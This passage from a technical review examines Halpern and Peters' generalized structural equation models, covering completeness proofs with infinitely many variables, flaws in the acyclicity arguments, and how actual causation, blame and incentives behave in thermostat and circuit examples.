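D5 and D9 have no counterparts here. D5 specifies the value of every endogenous variable, which would require an infinite formula. D9 concerns interventions that set all the variables or all but one. With infinitely many variables, there are uncountably many of these interventions, even if each variable can only be 0 or 1, so most of them have no name in the language. Without these two axioms, the infinite theory lacks the finite theory's way of recovering equations from outcomes.

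### Building a model from a formula

As in the finite case, we start with a formula that the axioms do not refute, extend it to a maximal consistent set C, and then try to use C to define the outcomes of a model.

With infinitely many values, some consistent sets have no model. Suppose that X has the values x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on, all of them named, and consider the set

⟨Y←y⟩*true*, [Y←y](X ≠ x₁), [Y←y](X ≠ x₂), [Y←y](X ≠ x₃), …

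Any finite part of this set is consistent, because X can have a value that does not appear in that part. But the whole set implies that setting Y to y has an outcome in which X has no value.

To avoid such sets, Halpern and Peters require C to be *acceptable*. Suppose C contains ⟨Y←y⟩φ, where φ is a conjunction of statements of the form X = x or X ≠ x. Then for every named variable Z, C must also contain a formula ⟨Y←y⟩ψ, where ψ includes everything in φ and also Z = z for some named value z. So whenever an outcome is possible according to C, C must also give a value for any named variable in that outcome.

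Their Lemma 6.4 shows that we can supply such a value while the set is still finite. Let θ be the conjunction of the formulas chosen so far, which is consistent and includes ⟨Y←y⟩φ. Suppose that adding ⟨Y←y⟩(φ ∧ X = x) would make the set inconsistent for every value x that θ mentions and for one value that it does not mention. Then we could prove θ ⇒ [Y←y](φ ⇒ X ≠ x) for each of these values, and by D2⁺ we could infer θ ⇒ [Y←y]¬φ. That would contradict ⟨Y←y⟩φ, which θ includes, so at least one of these values works.

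To cover every formula and variable, the construction goes through a list of formula-variable pairs, deciding one more formula and supplying one more value at each stage. The set contains only finitely many formulas at any stage, so a variable with infinitely many possible values always has one that doesn't appear in any of them.

We define the model by letting an assignment v be an outcome of Y←y if, for every *finite* set of named variables, C contains the formula meaning that these variables can have their values in v after Y←y. If C contains ⟨Y←y⟩φ, acceptability lets us choose values for the named variables one at a time to form an outcome in which φ is true. Conversely, suppose φ is true in some outcome of Y←y. Since φ depends on only finitely many variables, C contains ⟨Y←y⟩φ. The formulas true in the model are therefore exactly those in C.

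The preprint mishandles unnamed interventions and variables. It gives every unnamed intervention the same fixed outcome, although two interventions that set a variable to different values cannot share one. It also lets unnamed variables have any values, so outcomes can differ in those variables even when D10(b) is supposed to ensure that there is only one outcome. Both slips look repairable, at least when all interventions are allowed.

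A more important limitation is that the theorem covers single formulas (and so finite sets of premises), but not infinite sets of premises. For example, the statements that X is not x₁, not x₂, not x₃ and so on together imply that Y←y has no outcome. We cannot prove this conclusion from those statements, because a proof uses only finitely many premises, and any finite number of them leaves X a possible value. Barbero's axioms for indeterministic laws in *Axiomatizations of causal reasoning under indeterministic causal laws* are strongly complete, so they do cover infinite sets of premises. The limitation matters for continuous time because fully describing a particular circuit may take infinitely many formulas, and the theorem does not guarantee that we can prove everything that follows from them.

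### Problems with the acyclic case

The AAAI version leaves the proofs to the preprint, whose treatment of acyclicity is incomplete in two places. One concerns the soundness of D2⁺. The preprint's restatement of the theorem keeps D6⁺ among the axioms but omits acyclicity from the list of properties. The soundness proof takes a supposed counterexample, in which X has some value outside S, and replaces that value with the unmentioned value in S. It then checks that the new model has the right number of outcomes and is still coherent, but not that it is still acyclic.

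If the modeler allows all interventions, a simple repair is to exchange the two values everywhere, in both the interventions and the outcomes. This preserves all four properties. But the repair does not work if the modeler allows interventions that set X to one of the values and not the other.

In that case D2⁺ can fail. Consider a lamp L, which is 0 or 1, and a dial X, which can show any whole number. The only allowed interventions are doing nothing, setting the lamp to 0 or 1, and setting the dial to 0 or 1. Let φ be true exactly when the dial shows 0 in some outcome of L←1 but in no outcome of L←0, and the lamp is on in every outcome of X←0.

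Suppose φ is true and the model is coherent and acyclic. If nobody intervenes, the lamp cannot be off with the dial at 0, because by coherence it could then be off after X←0. Nor can it be off with the dial at 1. By coherence it could then be off after X←1, though not after X←0, so the dial would affect the lamp. But φ says that the lamp affects the dial, so there would be a cycle. Since φ does not mention the dial value 1, D2⁺ lets us infer that the lamp cannot be off at all. Yet the following model is coherent and acyclic, and it makes φ true:

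| Intervention | Lamp | Dial |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2 |
| L←0 | 0 | 2 |
| L←1 | 1 | 0 |
| X←0 | 1 | 0 |
| X←1 | 1 | 1 |

The lamp is off when nobody intervenes. Coherence would rule this out if setting the dial to 2 were allowed, but it is not. So when a system includes both D3 and D6⁺, the theorem requires a further condition on the allowed interventions. Adding D10 does not remove the need for this condition, because every intervention in the table already has exactly one outcome.

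The other problem is that the completeness proof has to find an acyclic ordering of infinitely many variables. It considers orderings of the first variable, then the first two, then the first three, and so on, inserting each new variable somewhere in the previous ordering. These orderings form a tree. D6⁺ ensures that at every stage at least one ordering passes the tests made so far. By König's lemma, an infinite tree has an infinite path if each node has finitely many branches. Here such a path gives an ordering of all the named variables.

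The preprint calls this ordering well-founded, meaning that it has no infinite sequence of earlier and earlier variables. But a new variable can go anywhere, including before all the others. In models of differential equations, variables are naturally ordered by time, and infinitely many rational times precede any time after 0. The last step of the proof nevertheless assumes that only finitely many variables come before X.

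If every variable has finitely many values, a compactness argument fills this gap. When every finite part of an assignment to the earlier variables is possible after an intervention, the whole assignment is then possible too. With infinitely many values, the constructed model may not be acyclic. Let P₁, P₂, P₃ and so on be 0 or 1, as is X, and let Z be a whole number. The allowed interventions set X or one of the P's:

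- X←1 has an outcome for each n = 0, 1, 2, …, in which the first n of the P's are 1, the rest are 0, and Z = n.
- X←0 has the corresponding outcomes and one more, in which all the P's are 1 and Z = 0.
- Setting any one of the P's gives X the same value and makes everything else 0.

Each of the P's affects X, so all of them must come before it. The value of X does not affect the possible values of any *finite* number of P's, and every instance of D6⁺ is true. But the P's can all be 1 only after X←0, so the model is not acyclic. If C contains exactly the formulas true in this model, the construction produces the same model.

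This example shows that reading a model off C is not always enough to find an acyclic model. It is consistent with the completeness theorem, which only requires each consistent formula to have some acyclic model.

### Questions left open

Halpern and Peters define coherence only for adding finitely many settings to an intervention. In the preprint they also consider "strong coherence", which allows infinitely many, and leave its axioms to future work. A model can be coherent without being strongly coherent. Suppose the variables X₁, X₂, X₃ and so on are 0 unless someone sets them to 1, and that Z, unless someone sets it, is 0 if an intervention sets finitely many variables and 1 if it sets infinitely many. This model is coherent, because adding finitely many settings never turns a finite intervention into an infinite one. But if someone sets every Xₙ to 0, the value it already has, Z changes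 from 0 to 1. D3 adds one setting at a time, so it cannot rule this out. Halpern and Peters add that the larger intervention may not have a name.

They also leave open what happens if the language has quantifiers, which would make it possible to say directly that X has some value. They believe their results hold for uncountable languages, with a name for every real number and every instant, but have not proved it. In their construction, they list the formulas and deal with them one by one, choosing only finitely many at each stage, so an uncountable language would need a different argument.

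## Do definitions of cause, blame and incentives still work?

Definitions that refer only to interventions and their outcomes carry over from SEMs to GSEMs, because both kinds of model supply these. For this reason, Peters and Halpern say in the abstract of the 2025 journal version that definitions of actual cause, responsibility, blame and explanation "can be immediately lifted". Definitions that use equations or arrows do not carry over. For example, *Actual Causation and Nondeterministic Causal Models* (Beckers 2025) defines an actual cause by deleting certain arrows from the causal graph and checking whether the effect then depends on the cause.

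### The Halpern–Pearl definition

An actual cause is an event that caused another in a particular case, as when an aspirin makes a patient's headache disappear. The natural test, whether the effect would have happened without the event, fails when a backup would have produced the same effect. In a standard example that Beckers discusses, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it. Suzy's throw was the cause, even though Billy's rock would have shattered the bottle if she had not thrown.

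Halpern and Pearl dealt with such cases by holding some facts as they actually were, and Halpern later modified their definition. Peters and Halpern use the modified version but also require the model to allow the intervention in AC2. Let v be the actual outcome. The event X = x, where X may stand for several variables, is an actual cause of φ if it meets three conditions.

- AC1: X = x and φ are both true in v.
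- AC2: For some values x′ of X and some set W of other variables, the model allows the intervention X←x′, W←w, where w gives the values of W in v, and ⟨X←x′, W←w⟩¬φ is true.
- AC3: No proper subset of the variables X, with their values in x, satisfies AC1 and AC2.

In the bottle example, W is whether Billy's rock hits. It did not actually hit, so we hold that fixed and suppose that Suzy does not throw. The bottle then survives, so Suzy's throw is a cause. Billy's throw is not a cause, because Suzy's rock shatters the bottle whether or not Billy throws.

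The added requirement can rule out causes we would expect to find. In the shell game, Suzy wins a dollar by turning over shell 1, but the GSEM has no intervention that leaves shell 1 unturned. AC2 therefore fails, so turning over shell 1 does not count as a cause of the win. The SEM has an extra variable for Suzy's choice, which we can set to shell 2. Peters and Halpern consider this variable redundant, but their definition of cause gives the expected answer only when the model includes it.

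AC2 also fails if the intervention has no outcome. *Causal Models with Constraints* (Beckers, Halpern and Hitchcock, 2023) describes a model that includes the temperature in both Celsius and Fahrenheit, linked by a constraint. An equation determines the Celsius temperature, and a patient suffers heatstroke at 40 °C or above. Suppose it is 40 °C, or 104 °F. Setting the Celsius variable to 35 prevents the heatstroke, so "it is 40 °C" is a cause. But setting the Fahrenheit variable to 95 leaves the Celsius variable at 40, which violates the constraint. This intervention therefore has no outcome, and "it is 104 °F" is not a cause. Beckers and colleagues add an operation that disconnects the Celsius variable from its equation, after which changing the Fahrenheit variable has the expected effect. In a GSEM, the modeler can specify directly that changing either variable changes the other.

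### Who saved the capacitor?

The operators of the circuit with the weak capacitor can save it by setting the current to 0 at time 4. The effect φ is that the charge never exceeds 6 after time 4. No formula of the causal language expresses φ, because it concerns infinitely many instants. The definition still makes sense as long as φ is either true or false in each outcome.

The event K(4) = 0 satisfies AC1, since the charge then stays below 6. For AC2, we can leave W empty and give K(4) the value it has without the operators' action, and the capacitor then breaks down. AC3 holds because K(4) is a single variable. K(4) = 0 is therefore a cause of the capacitor's survival. (The preprint's check of AC2 changes the current between times 3 and 4 instead of at time 4, but the result is the same.) If the operators set the charge rather than the current to 0, the capacitor breaks down, so AC1 fails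 and Q(4) = 0 is not a cause of its survival.

Without the operators' action the capacitor breaks down, so if we checked AC2 in the original model, it would hold even for irrelevant facts, such as the voltage at time 1. We should instead check it in the model where the operators have already acted, and let the new settings override theirs. Peters and Halpern define such models, but they don't mention them in their definition of cause.

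### The thermostat

Peters and Halpern found a more serious problem in a thermostat, a standard example of a hybrid automaton. The temperature falls by 0.1 degrees per unit of time while the heater is off and rises by 0.5 while it is on. The heater can switch on below 19 degrees and off above 21, and it must switch in time to keep the temperature between 18 and 22. The room starts at 20 degrees with the heater off. In the outcome they consider, the heater stays off until time 20, when the temperature reaches 18.

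Under the definition of cause, the heater being off during an interval before time 20 never counts as a cause of the temperature being 18 at time 20. If the heater is turned on during any such interval (a, b), and W keeps it off the rest of the time, the temperature rises by 0.5 per unit of time during the interval instead of falling by 0.1, so at time 20 it is 18 + 0.6(b − a). (The preprint has 0.5(b − a), which leaves out the cooling that would otherwise have occurred.) AC1 and AC2 therefore hold for every interval, however short. But AC3 requires a cause to be minimal, and every interval contains a shorter one, so none satisfies it. In a finite model, we can always reach a minimal cause by removing variables one at a time.

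Peters and Halpern think the problem disappears if the effect is that the temperature at time 20 is at most 19. They conclude that the heater being off during an interval is then a cause exactly when the interval has length 2, but this relies on the figure of 0.5. With the correct figure, the heater must be on for more than 5/3 units to bring the temperature above 19. Any interval longer than 5/3 contains a shorter one that is also longer than 5/3, so there is still no minimal interval.

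Changing the effect to "below 19" does not help either. An interval of length 5/3 now satisfies AC2, but so does the same interval with one instant removed, because one instant of heating makes no difference to the temperature.

### Single instants and "some interval"

To avoid this problem, Peters and Halpern propose treating single instants as causes. If someone sets the heater to "on" at time t, there is an outcome in which it stays on for a while and the room is warmer than 18 degrees at time 20. AC2 requires only one such outcome, and a single variable is minimal. So for every t between 0 and 20, the heater being off at time t is a cause.

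This solution depends on the angle bracket in AC2. In another outcome the heater switches off again immediately and the temperature at time 20 is still 18, so with a square bracket no instant would be a cause. Beckers distinguishes these two readings and favors the weaker one, on which the effect *might* have been different. Beckers's reason is that a cause gives us some control over the effect, which only requires that changing the cause can change the effect.

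Peters and Halpern believe that this solution works for all hybrid automata that allow interventions at single instants, but they have not tried to prove it. The solution fails for the thermostat if the modeler allows only interventions over intervals, and they see no reason to expect it to work for other systems.

It fails in the circuit example. Suppose the operators open the circuit at time 3 and leave it open, so the charge stays at 3.72. Suppose also that each allowed intervention consists of finitely many settings, at instants or over intervals. A current of 23 for a tenth of a time unit would push the charge above 6, and so would a current of 230 for a hundredth. Every interval with no current therefore satisfies AC1 and AC2, but so do shorter intervals within it. Changing the current at a single instant adds no charge, so single instants are not causes either. No part of keeping the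 circuit open is therefore a cause of the capacitor's survival.

Peters and Halpern also suggest allowing a weaker kind of cause, namely that the heater was off during *some* interval. Halpern and Pearl had rejected disjunctive causes ("A or B") because they saw "no truly disjunctive causes once all the relevant facts are known". Günther quotes this remark in *Disjunctive Antecedents for Causal Models*, but finds the philosopher Sartorio's argument for disjunctive causes convincing and extends the definition to include them. The thermostat example supports Günther's view, because no particular interval is a cause even though we know exactly when the heater was off.

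Peters and Halpern do not develop this suggestion, and it has a problem in the thermostat example. For the disjunction to be false, the heater would have to be on practically all the time. The temperature would then reach 22 at time 4, and the thermostat prevents it from going higher. The disjunction is therefore true in every outcome, so AC2 fails.

We can avoid this by considering a shorter period. If the heater is on for the first 4 units and off afterwards, the temperature at time 20 is 20.4, so "the heater was off during some part of the first 4 units" satisfies AC2. But the same is true for the first 2 units, the first unit, and so on. Each of these claims is stronger than the one before, and none is the strongest. AC3 compares sets of variables, so we would need a new condition to choose among the claims.

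### Other ways to define causes over time

Researchers who check computer systems for errors face a similar problem, because these systems can run forever. In *Synthesis of Temporal Causality* (2024), Finkbeiner, Frenkel and colleagues define a cause as a property of a system's inputs, such as "x occurs infinitely often". They can count one run of the system as closer to the actual run than another if its changes to the inputs are a subset of the other's. One might then require that the closest runs without the property also lack the effect.

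But there may be no closest run. For example, if x actually occurs at every step, then among the runs in which x occurs only finitely often, none is closest, because adding one more x always gives a closer one. Finkbeiner and colleagues therefore require that for every input sequence without the property, there is one at least as close to the actual one that also lacks the property and can lead to a run without the effect. The cause is the smallest set of input sequences that meets this condition and includes the actual one. They proved that there is exactly one cause if the actual inputs guarantee the effect, and none otherwise.

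Their systems have finitely many states and move in discrete steps, but the same idea would give a sensible answer for the thermostat. Suppose the input is the times at which the heater is on, and the effect is that the temperature at time 20 is at most 19. The cause is then that the heater was on for a total of at most 5/3 time units. We don't have to find a minimal set of instants, because the cause is a claim about the total heating time.

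In *Closure and Complexity of Temporal Causality*, Carelli, Finkbeiner and Siber (2025) showed that under this definition, if the effect is that something bad never happens, as with "the charge never exceeds 6", the cause also has this form. But an effect of the form "from some point on, this always holds" can have a cause of a different form. They also proved that the size of the automaton describing the cause can be doubly exponential in the size of the effect's description.

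Another approach is to allow only finite causes. *Counterfactual Explanations for MITL Violations* (2024) does this for timed automata, which are finite-state machines with real-valued clocks. It adapts Halpern and Pearl's definition but describes each cause as a finite set of events, and a finite set cannot get smaller forever.

Khan, Mehmood and Zilles (2026), in *On the Semantics of Primary Cause in Hybrid Dynamic Domains*, define causes as actions, and a history contains only finitely many actions. In their example of a nuclear plant, the core temperature rises by 35 degrees per second if a pipe ruptures, 55 if the cooling system fails and 100 if both happen. To test a cause, they remove it from the history, along with any actions it preempted, and check whether the effect still follows. They object that Halpern and Peters gave no definition of causation, which is true of the AAAI paper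 but not of its companion preprint. Their approach does not help with the thermostat, where nobody acts and the heater stays off.

The definition in the preprint also works well when changes happen through separate events. Peters and Halpern apply it to a simulated chemical mixture in which reactions occur at random times and interventions can block them. One reaction enables another if it was the last to put a molecule into a state the other needs. It prevents another if it was the last to put a molecule into a state that rules the other out. If a later reaction happened because nobody blocked an earlier one, a chain of enablements and preventions links the two.

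### Responsibility and blame

Chockler and Halpern extended the definition of causality to cover responsibility and blame (Aleksandrowicz, Chockler and colleagues, 2014, *The computational complexity of structure-based causality*). The degree of responsibility depends on how much else would have to change before the cause became decisive. If a candidate wins by 11 votes to 0, five other voters would have to switch before one voter's switch could change the result, so each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. If the vote is 6 to 5, each voter in the majority has a degree of responsibility of 1.

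This way of counting gives strange results for the thermostat. If the modeler allows interventions at single instants, the heater being off at any one instant is fully responsible for the temperature at time 20. If the modeler allows only interventions over intervals, the heater has no responsibility, because no interval is a cause.

An agent's degree of blame is its expected degree of responsibility, given what it believed before acting. This requires probabilities, which Peters and Halpern assign to contexts, as in SEMs. But if someone switches the heater on for an instant, the same context may allow it to stay on or to switch off again. To calculate blame, the modeler would also have to say how likely each outcome is.

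The missing minimal cause also affects any definition of harm that requires an action to have caused a bad result. Intention depends less on actual causes. To find out whether an agent intended a result, we can ask whether it would have acted differently if the result had been certain anyway. This only requires comparing its choices under different interventions.

### Agents and incentives

GSEMs were designed with physical systems in mind, but the same reasoning should apply to models of agents. A structural causal influence model is an SEM in which some variables are an agent's decisions and others are its payoffs. A causal game is a similar model with several agents. In both, we can define incentives using interventions. An agent that makes its best decision has an incentive to influence a variable if setting that variable to the value it would have had under another decision would change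 the agent's payoff.

For example, suppose the circuit's operators get a reward if the capacitor survives, and they can either set the current to 0 at time 4 or do nothing. Their best decision is to set it to 0. If they had done nothing, the charge at time 5 would have been 7.20, and giving it that value would destroy the capacitor. So they have an incentive to influence the charge at time 5. They have no incentive to influence the charge at time 4, which is the same whichever they choose.

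This calculation uses only interventions and outcomes, so it works in a GSEM. But in a GSEM we can't rule out an incentive just by looking at a graph, as we often can in an SEM, where the agent can have an incentive only if a path of arrows leads from its decision through the variable to its payoff.

With infinitely many options, there may also be no best decision. Suppose an agent wants the room to be above 18 degrees at time 20. Its payoff is 1 minus the heating time if it succeeds, and 0 if it does not. Any positive amount of heating is enough, so halving the heating time always increases the payoff, but not heating at all fails. We therefore cannot define the agent's incentives by starting from its best decision.

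Infinite ranges can arise even when each agent has only two actions. Some causal games have variables for the agents' policies, the rules by which they choose their actions. If an agent can choose at random, its policy can give the first action any probability between 0 and 1. An SEM with finite ranges cannot include such a policy variable, but a GSEM can.

We might then fix one agent's policy and take the outcomes to be the equilibria among the other agents, in which none of them can gain by changing only its own policy. There may be several equilibria or, in some games with infinitely many actions, none. A GSEM can represent both cases, but the first agent's expected payoff is undefined unless the modeler specifies which equilibrium the others will play, or what they will do if there is none.
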